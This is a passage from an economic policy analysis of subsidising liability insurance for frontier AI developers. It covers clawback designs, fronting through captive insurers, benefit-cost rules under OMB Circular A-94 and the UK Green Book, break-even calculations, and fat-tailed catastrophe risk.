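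Collecting repayments can take much longer than paying out subsidies. Technology Partnerships Canada funded industrial research under contracts signed between 1996 and 2006, and companies repaid the money once the resulting products could earn revenue. The responsible ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, reported that repayments were in line with its forecasts but that it did not expect the last of them until 2035. It also said that a successor fund manages the old contracts. An AI scheme with five years of subsidies and a five-year delay before repayment would need staff for at least ten years, and for longer if developers repaid through a levy.

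### Repayment for breaking safety conditions

The state could instead demand repayment from developers that break the safety conditions. This rewards care directly, but the size of the penalty and the chance of detection limit the incentive. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a $15 million penalty gives a developer reason to take precautions that cost up to $7.5 million a year.

More expensive precautions need a much larger penalty. The precaution in the $500 billion example cost $80 million a year. A contract could require a developer that breached it to repay all the subsidy it had received, which comes to $150 million after five years. That would deter a developer from skipping the precaution in the fifth year alone if the chance of detection was above 53%. But a developer that skipped it every year and was caught only at the end would have saved $400 million and would repay only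 $150 million. A clawback of this size can enforce record-keeping and routine tests, but expensive precautions need a stronger penalty, such as losing the insurance or the right to operate.

Detection depends on competent, independent inspectors. According to CSIS, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already sells cover only to customers that meet its own safety standard, and outside evaluators check them every quarter. However, that standard is for AI agents, and a pass by a customer-service agent is little evidence of whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen. For such dangers, Trout and colleagues suggest the government could give insurers summary scores from classified national-security tests. The same scores could help officials decide whether a developer had broken its conditions.

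CSIS also describes state laws that might supply the inspectors. Illinois and New York require frontier developers to obtain outside audits, but neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence. Connecticut will license up to five verification organisations in a pilot that starts in July 2027. An Ohio bill would go further by forbidding the staff of such organisations to own shares in the companies they check. That rule would matter more if an inspector's finding could cost the developer $150 million.

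The Canadian programme shows that breaches can be common even when the condition is simple. *TPC compliance audit finds 11 companies in breach of conditions* (Research Money, 2005) reports that an audit of 47 companies found 11 in apparent breach for making banned contingency payments. One had repaid the fee it gave a lobbyist, and three others had 30 days to answer a notice of default. Auditors can find a payment in a company's accounts, but they would have a harder time proving that a developer had run a safety test carelessly.

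Officials could avoid having to reclaim money by paying $15 million at once and the other $15 million after five years of compliance. A developer that broke the rules would not receive the second payment. But the delay now hurts the state, because the later payment costs the government $12.3 million in today's money and is worth only $7.5 million to a developer that discounts at 15%. For a developer that complies, each dollar of benefit costs the state about $1.22.

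### Repayment when no claim occurs

It may seem fair for the developer to repay if it never makes a claim, and this version would also raise the most money. With a 1% yearly chance of a claim, the developer has about a 95% chance of going five years without one, so the $15 million repayment is worth $11.7 million to the government today.

An accident would cancel the developer's debt, making the accident $15 million cheaper for the developer. No sensible company would cause a disaster to save $15 million, but it might handle small claims differently. If a developer could settle a weak lawsuit for $1 million, it would have a reason to do so through the policy, because one claim would cancel the $15 million debt. A retention of more than $15 million would prevent this, but it would be simpler not to let a claim cancel the debt.

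### Recovery after a disaster

Making the developer repay $15 million of subsidy after a claim would reverse the incentive, since an accident would then cost it that much more. But after a large enough disaster, the developer could not repay in full. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of harm, the $2 billion policy leaves victims with claims of $498 billion. If all creditors rank equally, each gets about ten cents on the dollar. The state recovers about $1.5 million of its $15 million, and the victims receive that much less. If the disaster also destroys $30 billion of the company's value, the state recovers about $600,000.

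The state would recover the full $15 million if it ranked ahead of other creditors or deducted the money from the insurance payout, but in both cases the full amount would come out of the victims' compensation.

Ordinary public loans show the same difference between solvent and insolvent borrowers on a much smaller scale. The British culture department lent £474 million to 120 sports and arts organisations during the pandemic. According to the National Audit Office's *DCMS makes progress in recovering COVID-era sports and culture loans*, the department has collected 97% of the repayments due so far, but expects to lose up to £29 million, about 6% of the amount lent, on loans to borrowers that have since become insolvent. Unlike an AI developer after a catastrophe, those borrowers did not also have to compensate victims.

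To recover money after a very large loss, the state would have to charge companies that did not cause the loss. The American terrorism programme does this with surcharges on policyholders, and the nuclear scheme does it with payments from other reactor owners. Friedman's plan, which he summarised for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would charge rival AI developers, but the money would pay victims rather than refund a subsidy.

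### Which developers would the clawback put off?

A developer that compares costs and benefits will treat the repayment as part of the price. With the plain subsidy, the policy costs the developer $20 million a year. The success-based clawback raises that to $26.0 million if the developer discounts future repayments at 15%. A developer that values the cover at $23 million a year would accept the plain subsidy and refuse the one with the clawback. A judgment-proof developer might need a subsidy of 96% before insurance was worth buying, so even a small clawback could lead it to refuse.

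If developers are failing to buy cover out of inertia, the subsidy needs nearly the opposite design. A developer that would gain from the policy even at the full price of $50 million only needs a prompt to consider it, so the state could ask for all of its money back with interest. But a clawback adds a long contract for lawyers to read, which might give a company that keeps postponing the decision another excuse to delay.

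A developer that wants cover but is short of cash would also have little objection to the clawback. At a 40% discount rate, the expected repayment has a present value of only $2.2 million, and the developer repays nothing if its business fails to grow. Repayment on success makes most sense for this kind of buyer. It isn't obvious that any frontier developer is that short of cash, since even one with $2.5 billion in the bank could pay a $50 million premium with 2% of its cash.

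These differences make it hard to choose a single clawback rate. A high rate saves public money on inert buyers but puts off calculating ones, and officials may not know which kind a company is. They could offer developers a choice between a small grant and a larger repayable subsidy. A company's choice would give officials some indication of how much it needed the cash, although a company that expected to fail would also prefer the repayable money.

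### When insurers keep the subsidy

If the real obstacle is a shortage of insurers, the clawback can leave the developer owing repayments on a subsidy that went mostly to the insurer. If insurers respond to the $30 million subsidy by raising the premium from $50 million to $74 million, the developer pays $44 million after the subsidy. It saves $6 million now but takes on a repayment that costs it $6.0 million in today's money, so it gains nothing, while the insurer gains $24 million. A developer that saw this coming would refuse to pay so much, which would limit the price rise, but a developer that looked only at this year's bill might accept the higher premium.

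The clawback gives developers a little more reason to bargain over the premium. Under a plain 60% subsidy, each extra dollar of premium costs the developer 40 cents. If it must also return half the subsidy on success, the same dollar costs it about 52 cents, counting the later repayment at its present value. A subsidy fixed in dollars would give it more reason to bargain, because it would pay all of any increase. The state could also require several competing quotes, though that would achieve little if only one insurer was willing to sell.

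Another option is to claw money back from the insurer. After five years without a claim, the insurer of the $2 billion policy would have collected $250 million in premiums, and the contract could require it to return part of them. A no-claim condition creates less of a perverse incentive here, because the insurer does not run the AI system and would lose far more from a $2 billion claim than it would save by avoiding the clawback. But $150 million of the premiums is loading, the amount charged above expected claims. If the state took too much of it, investors would put their capital elsewhere and the shortage would get worse.

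### Ways round the rules

The most profitable trick would be to exploit the subsidy rather than the repayment, through an arrangement known as fronting. A licensed insurer issues the policy and then passes most of the risk to another company, which may be the customer's own captive. If the insurer passes 95% of the $50 million premium and the $2 billion risk to the developer's captive, the captive receives $47.5 million and the insurer keeps only $100 million of the risk. Because the developer has paid only $20 million, its group is $27.5 million better off in a year without claims.

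Even after repaying $15 million, the group would make a comfortable profit at public expense. The state could prevent this by tracing the risk through every reinsurance contract and subsidising only the part that leaves the group. Here it would pay 60% of $2.5 million, or $1.5 million, instead of $30 million.

A developer could also hide revenue in its affiliates. If the repayment threshold were $10 billion, a developer with $12 billion in sales might get below it by moving $3 billion to a sister company. Officials could respond by using the ultimate parent's consolidated accounts, which combine the revenue of every company in the group. They would still have to watch for sales through outside partners, such as a cloud company that resells the developer's models and records the customer payments as its own revenue. Counting the parent's revenue would make Google and Meta almost certain to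 repay under any threshold that a smaller developer might miss.

Few companies would relocate to avoid a $15 million debt, or even the $75 million that could build up over five years of subsidies. A developer might still leave the debt behind if it moved abroad or sold its business for other reasons. The contract could make the full sum due at once in those cases and bind any company that took over the models. Shanghai already applies a similar rule when a company cancels its subsidised loan insurance. A government would have more trouble with a developer that had not yet joined the scheme, because another country could offer it the same subsidy without a clawback.

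### Developers with plenty of cash

The $30 million subsidy is about 0.02% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, and the company would probably pass any reasonable revenue threshold for repayment. The scheme would then amount to a $15 million grant plus a $15 million interest-free loan, and the loan would cost the state $2.7 million in lost interest. Each year of cover would still cost taxpayers $17.7 million, or 35% of the premium.

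The AI insurer George Lewin-Smith says the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it. If he is right, they need insurers willing to sell them that much cover, and don't need a subsidy. If he is wrong and they don't think the policy is worth its price, a $17.7 million subsidy might persuade them to buy it, but it would do little for victims whom the developers could compensate without insurance.

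A means test could exclude any developer whose liquid assets exceeded, for example, ten times the policy limit, or $20 billion for the $2 billion policy. Anthropic would have to pay its own premium, while a developer with $2.5 billion in the bank would qualify for the subsidy. The rule would save money, but the industry has so few companies that very few might be left to use the subsidy.

Even rich developers could face losses far beyond their means. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Hindustan Times that the biggest companies' potential liabilities run into tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that promised protection on that scale could charge for it. Trout and colleagues report that the American nuclear liability scheme has earned the government modest net revenue.

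## How would a benefit-cost test judge the subsidy?

A policy passes a benefit-cost test if its total benefits to everyone in a country exceed its total costs to them. A scheme can pass or fail this test whether it earns or loses money for the treasury.

The subsidy could make developers more or less careful, which would change how much harm AI systems cause. It could also move risk from people whom a loss would ruin to people who can bear it more easily. And it would use real resources, since engineers who inspect developers' safeguards can't do other work during that time.

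The subsidy payment itself does not change the net benefit, because it is a transfer. If the state gives a developer $30 million, taxpayers lose exactly what the developer gains. The clawback is a transfer in the other direction. But the taxes that fund the subsidy also discourage some work and investment, and economists call this additional loss the excess burden.

### Official rules in the United States and Britain

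American officials would use Circular A-94, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) guide to judging federal programmes. The Biden administration replaced the 1992 edition in November 2023. In April 2025, Russell Vought, OMB's current director, revoked the newer edition and reinstated the 1992 one with immediate effect (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

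Under OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), analysts leave transfers out of the total but describe who gains and loses from them. OMB says a transfer programme can still do more harm than good, because delivering and financing it takes resources. It also warns that when a subsidy covers things people would do anyway, "only incremental gains should be recorded as benefits". Subsidising a developer that would have bought insurance without help therefore adds nothing to the benefits.

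The main calculation uses a discount rate of 7% a year after inflation. For most public investments, analysts must then repeat it with public spending multiplied by 1.25, which allows for an excess burden of 25 cents on each dollar of tax. The budget office also publishes much lower rates based on the Treasury's borrowing costs, such as 1.3% after inflation over five years. But Vought (2026), in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, reminds agencies that these rates do not apply to benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

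A law that made insurance compulsory might fall under different guidance. *Efficiency vs Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis* explains that Circular A-4 covers federal regulation, while A-94 covers discretionary grants. The government also rescinded the 2023 edition of A-4 in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 edition, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, which criticises the reversal, says the 2003 edition set discount rates of 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption, while the 2023 edition used 2% for both.

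British officials use HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), which the finance ministry revised in February 2026. It lets analysts either leave transfers out or count them as both a cost and a benefit, as long as they show separately which groups gain or lose. The choice affects the ratio of benefits to costs. Suppose a scheme costs society $50 million and brings $100 million in benefits, a ratio of 2. Adding $60 million of transfers to both sides lowers the ratio to about 1.5, although the net gain is still $50 million. Critics had complained that officials relied too heavily on such ratios, and the ministry promised clearer guidance on them, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*.

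HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* set the British discount rate at 3.5% after inflation. In September 2026 the ministry announced a cut to 3%, with full details due in the budget of October 28 (Parashuraman, Reuters). An independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), had recommended 3% in June. It also proposed an exceptional rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, whose benefits come mostly in disasters. Its examples include preparing for pandemics, and preventing an AI-enabled epidemic seems similar. The ministry would have to approve the lower rate in each case.

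The discount rate matters little if the subsidy prevents harm in the year the state pays it, but much more if a few years of subsidy are supposed to create a lasting market. Preventing $100 million of harm twenty years from now is worth $26 million today at 7%, $55 million at 3% and $74 million at 1.5%.

Both governments also focus on effects on their own people. American analysts report effects abroad separately, and British analysts normally count only effects on UK residents. An epidemic or a runaway AI system would cause harm across borders, so a national test could leave out most of the harm.

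### Five developers

Suppose only one of five frontier developers would buy the $2 billion policy without a subsidy. The state offers to pay 60% of the premium, with a clawback if the developer prospers. Two more developers then buy it, and the other two still refuse.

After the expected repayments, each subsidy costs the state $20.1 million in today's money. Three of them come to $60.4 million before rounding. These are transfers, so only their excess burden counts as a social cost:

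0.25 × $60.4 million = $15.1 million.

Administration costs another $5 million, about as much as Carpenter and colleagues report for the American terrorism insurance programme.

The two new policies also use resources. Suppose half of each policy's $30 million loading pays for staff, inspections and the cost to investors of bearing the risk, and the other half is extra profit that insurers earn because they have few competitors. The profit is a transfer, so each new policy has a real cost of $15 million. The third policy adds no real cost, because its insurer would have used the same resources without the subsidy.

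Social cost = $15.1 million + $5 million + $30 million = $50.1 million a year.

The total depends on the assumption that half the loading is profit. If all the loading paid for real resources, the total would be $80.1 million. Applying OMB's 1.25 multiplier strictly would also add $1.3 million to administration costs, an amount the simpler sum leaves out.

### The same scheme in the government's accounts

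In the first year, the treasury pays $90 million in subsidies and $5 million for administration. It expects to get $36 million back five years later, so the budget cost in today's money is $65.4 million. This is more than the social cost of $50.1 million, because most of the money the treasury loses goes to somebody else.

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, use another measure, the marginal value of public funds:

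what the beneficiaries would pay for the policy ÷ its net cost to the government.

They calculated it for 133 American policy changes. Spending on the health and education of poor children did best, and many of those programmes paid for themselves through later tax revenue.

The measure shows how much benefit each public dollar buys, but someone must still judge whether the beneficiaries deserve it. If the subsidy attracts no new buyers, the developer that would have insured anyway receives $20.1 million, and the government spends $25.1 million including administration. The ratio of 0.8 may look respectable, even though the subsidy only transfers money to the developer's shareholders.

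Now suppose the two new buyers join, are barely better off than before, and become 5% safer. If their expected harm was $2 billion a year, outsiders gain $100 million. The first developer still gains $20.1 million and insurers make $30 million in extra profit, so the ratio is $150.1 million ÷ $65.4 million, or about 2.3. This ratio leaves out the excess burden, and a government would instead compare it with the ratio for a tax rise that could pay for the scheme, or for another use of the money.

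The cost of public insurance is harder to see in the government's accounts than the cost of a premium subsidy. The American budget records most federal insurance on a cash basis, meaning when money comes in or goes out. Free reinsurance for the upper $1 billion of the $2 billion policy would therefore appear to cost nothing until a disaster happened, even though its expected cost is $10 million a year.

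Fair-value accounting instead records what a private investor would charge to make the same promise. If investors wanted 2.5 times the expected loss, the promise would cost $25 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office has published fair-value estimates for federal lending alongside official figures that discount future losses at the Treasury's borrowing rates.

Opponents of fair value say that a government can bear risk more cheaply than investors can. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed in 1970 that, under certain conditions, a government can spread a loss over so many taxpayers that the risk costs almost nothing. Freeman and Groom think recent evidence makes this argument hard to defend for public projects in general. The argument would fit an AI disaster poorly, because taxpayers would have to pay when they were already worse off. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with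 about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown.

Fair value can also overstate the social cost when insurers are scarce, because part of the market price is then profit. If half the loading on the $1 billion promise is profit, the social cost is $17.5 million a year, between the expected loss and the market price.

### How much harm would the cover have to prevent?

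A break-even calculation gives the safety improvement that insurance would have to produce among new buyers for the scheme to pay for itself. It doesn't require an estimate of the actual effect. British officials call the break-even figure a switching value, and HM Treasury covers it in the Green Book's section on sensitivity analysis.

Suppose each new buyer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the average disaster costs society $100 billion. Expected harm is then $1 billion a year for each of them and $2 billion for the pair. To break even, the cover must reduce it by

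$50.1 million ÷ $2 billion = 2.5%.

If the average disaster costs only $10 billion, expected harm is $100 million per developer, and the cover must reduce it by 25% for the scheme to break even. If expected harm is below about $25 million per developer, the scheme can't break even, because it costs more than all the harm it could prevent.

The results also depend on who buys:

| Who buys | Social cost a year | Break-even if expected harm is $1 billion each | If it is $100 million each |
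|---|---|---|---|
| One developer anyway, two because of the subsidy | $50.1 million | 2.5% | 25% |
| One anyway, one because of the subsidy | $30.1 million | 3.0% | 30% |
| Three anyway, two because of the subsidy | $60.2 million | 3.0% | 30% |
| One anyway, nobody because of the subsidy | $10.0 million | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |
| All five under a mandate | $65.0 million | 1.6% | 16% |

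If the subsidy attracts no additional buyers, society still loses $10 million to administration and the excess burden of taxation, and gets no extra safety.

If we leave out the excess burden, as OMB's main calculation does, the cost of the original scheme falls to $35 million and the break-even reduction falls to about 1.8%.

Although the reductions in the table are small, the cover could have no effect on expected harm or could increase it. If insurers don't make the new buyers any safer, society loses the full $50.1 million. If moral hazard raises the new buyers' expected harm by 1%, the loss grows to $70.1 million.

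Cheaper cover might also encourage developers to expand their risky activities. If all three subsidised developers expanded them by 1%, they would add $30 million of expected harm, and the cover would then have to make the two new buyers 4% safer for the subsidy to break even. Customers would benefit from the additional AI services, but a developer expands until further business is barely profitable, so the net gain is probably small.

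These figures include harm to foreigners unless the analyst excludes it. If three-quarters of the $1 billion fell on people abroad and an American test excluded that share, the break-even reduction would rise from 2.5% to 10%.

### Comparing the subsidy with a mandate

A mandate would add four policies, since one of the five developers would insure anyway, while the subsidy would add two. The four policies would cost $60 million in real resources and $5 million in administration, or $65 million in total. The state would pay no premiums, so it would not have to raise taxes to fund subsidies. The four new buyers have a combined expected harm of $4 billion, and the cover would have to reduce it by only 1.6% for the benefits to match the costs.

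The mandate does better than the subsidy only if insurance makes developers safe enough to cut harm by more than about 0.75%. If insurance cuts harm by 2.5%, the subsidy breaks even and the mandate gains $35 million a year. If insurance has no effect on harm, the mandate loses $65 million and the subsidy loses $50.1 million. The mandate loses more because developers buy more insurance under it.

The calculation also assumes that every developer stays and can find an insurer. If developers closed or moved abroad, the country could lose useful services and some of its influence over how they manage risk. At a 2.5% reduction, those losses would have to exceed $35 million a year for the mandate to do worse than the subsidy. A developer that moved abroad could still harm people in the country it had left, so officials could not count all of its expected harm as a saving.

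### Who would gain and lose?

The total hides large movements of money. For the original scheme, before any change in harm, they are:

| Group | Gain or loss a year |
|---|---|
| Taxpayers, including administration and the excess burden | −$80.5 million |
| The developer that would have insured anyway | +$20.1 million |
| The two new buyers, from premiums after the subsidy and clawback | −$59.7 million |
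| Insurers and their investors, from extra profit | +$30.0 million |
| New buyers or victims, from expected insurance payouts | +$40.0 million |
| Everyone together | −$50.1 million |

The $40 million of expected payouts adds to victims' compensation only where the new buyers could not have paid the claims themselves, and otherwise protects the buyers' shareholders.

A new buyer that benefits from all its payouts still pays more than it expects to get back, so it must value the policy for some other reason, such as preventing a cash crisis. That extra value must be at least $6 million to $10 million a year for each buyer, depending on how heavily the buyer discounts the future repayment. If all of this is a gain to society, the social cost falls to between $30 million and $38 million, and the break-even reduction to between 1.5% and 1.9%. But some of it may come from keeping business that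 the developer would otherwise lose to rivals, which is only a transfer. Trout treats such financial gains as separate from any reduction in harm and largely sets them aside.

Compensation for victims is harder to count. If every dollar counts equally, moving a dollar from an insurer to a victim leaves the net benefit unchanged. But most people would say a dollar does more good for someone who has just lost her home or income.

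British appraisal can allow for this with welfare weights, which count gains for poorer people more heavily. Freeman and Groom recommend a formula under which a dollar counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. If all $40 million of expected payouts went to victims who had lost half their income and would otherwise receive nothing, the payouts would be worth $95 million. The extra $55 million would cover the scheme's social cost even if insurance made nobody safer.

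But the weights have to apply to the other groups too. If the owners of the insurers and the first developer have ten times the income of an average taxpayer, a dollar for them counts as about 6 cents. The $50 million that those owners gain is then worth only $3 million, which cancels $47 million of the $55 million. (Pension funds own part of many insurers, so the real adjustment could be smaller.)

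The state could also promise to pay the same victims itself. The expected cost would be the same $40 million a year, and at 25% the excess burden would be $10 million. That $10 million is much less than the $50.1 million spent to arrange the payments through insurers, but taxpayers would bear the risk, and developers would face neither premiums nor inspections. If compensation is the main aim, the subsidy is an expensive way to provide it. If the government would compensate victims anyway, the insurance payouts mostly save public money, and counting them as a gain to victims too would be double counting.

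OMB's approach rests on the idea that the people who gain from a policy could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Nobody can compensate people killed in a disaster, so analysts value lives by what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the $50.1 million scheme breaks even if it saves about five lives a year on average.

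### When tiny probabilities decide the result

All the break-even percentages depend on a guess about expected harm, which becomes much less stable once it includes the worst disasters. Suppose analysts add a one-in-a-million yearly chance that each developer causes human extinction. At $10 million a life, the loss of eight billion lives comes to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's annual output. The added risk therefore raises each developer's expected harm by $80 billion a year. To break even, the cover would then have to reduce harm by only 0.03%, so almost any belief that insurers reduce harm would justify the subsidy.

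If the chance is one in a billion, counting extinction adds only $80 million a year for each developer, and the break-even reduction is 2.3%, close to the figure without extinction. Informed people disagree by far more than this. Dario Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, while others think the danger is negligible.

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed how serious the problem is in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. His argument starts from what analysts can learn from limited data. If they knew exactly how widely outcomes vary, they might use the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which the probability of an outcome falls rapidly toward zero as it becomes more extreme. The chance of a result six standard deviations above average is about one in a billion.

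But analysts have to estimate the spread as well, and they might have underestimated it. Averaging over all the spreads that the data allow gives a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which extreme outcomes become rare much more slowly. With Student's t-distribution, which statisticians use when they have few observations, the chance of a result six units above average can be about one in 500. (That is the figure for four degrees of freedom, which corresponds to about five observations.)

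Weitzman then considers how much an extra dollar is worth after a catastrophe. In a standard economic model, a dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer. With a common choice of risk aversion, a tenfold fall in consumption makes it 100 times as valuable. Suppose each further tenfold fall is 20 times less likely than the one before. Its contribution to the expected value of a dollar is then

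100 ÷ 20 = 5 times as large as the previous one.

The contributions keep growing, so the total has no upper limit. If each fall were 1,000 times less likely than the one before, each contribution would be a tenth of the previous one and the total would be finite.

When the total is infinite, the model implies that people today should sacrifice almost everything to secure one more unit of consumption in the worst future. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". He recognised that analysts could avoid it by putting a finite value on civilisation's survival, but the answer would then depend heavily on the value they chose.

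William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He also stressed that societies can learn about a danger and act before the worst happens. An AI system that escapes control within days would leave less time for this than a climate that warms over decades.

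Robert Pindyck (2011) objected to the infinite value itself in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. If the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, the infinite value becomes finite, even with a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may give more weight to serious but less extreme disasters.

A government also has to compare AI with other possible catastrophes. If it would give up nearly all its income to make AI safer, it would have to do the same for pandemics and nuclear war, which it could not afford. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be wrong to prevent every catastrophe whose prevention would be worth the cost on its own, because spending on one leaves less for the others.

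These objections rule out an infinite answer, but large finite answers still depend heavily on guesses. Even if Weitzman were right, his argument would give little direct support to this subsidy. The insurer pays at most $2 billion whether a disaster costs $3 billion or $3 trillion, so the policy covers very little of the loss in the worst disasters. Almost all of its value against those disasters comes from helping to prevent them.

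Stakes this large also mean that a small mistake about how insurance affects the risk has a large effect on the result. If the cover lowered each new buyer's yearly chance of causing extinction by one in a billion, the calculation above would show a benefit of $160 million a year. If moral hazard raised that chance by the same amount, it would show a loss of $160 million a year. Anyone who justifies the subsidy by the risk of extinction therefore needs a good reason to think that insurance would reduce that risk at all, and a larger estimate of the stakes doesn't provide one.

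### What a break-even figure can do

A break-even figure lets people discuss what an inspector might find without first agreeing on the probability of a disaster. Someone who believes that expected harm is $1 billion per developer has to argue that the subsidy would reduce it by 2.5%, while someone who believes it is $100 million has to argue for a 25% reduction.

The figure can't be checked afterwards, though. If a typical disaster costs $100 billion, preventing $50.1 million of expected harm a year means preventing one disaster about every 2,000 years. OMB wants agencies to plan to regularly evaluate whether a programme has delivered its expected benefits. For this scheme, evaluators would have to look for earlier signs, such as whether insurers found serious faults that developers had missed and whether those faults were then fixed by the developers.

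Better information could narrow some of the guesses. Carpenter and colleagues describe a modelled attack on nuclear plants in which losses exceeded $240 billion. They argue that imagining such disasters is useful even when the loss estimates are imprecise, because it prompts people to think of precautions. But the benefit-cost test also requires the probability of a disaster and, above all, how much insurance would change that probability.

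For most disasters, an analyst can count both prevention and any added protection from insurance payouts as benefits of the subsidy. For human extinction, only prevention counts, because insurance cannot compensate anyone. The insurer would never pay an extinction claim, so it has no financial reason to lower the premium for a precaution that prevents only extinction.
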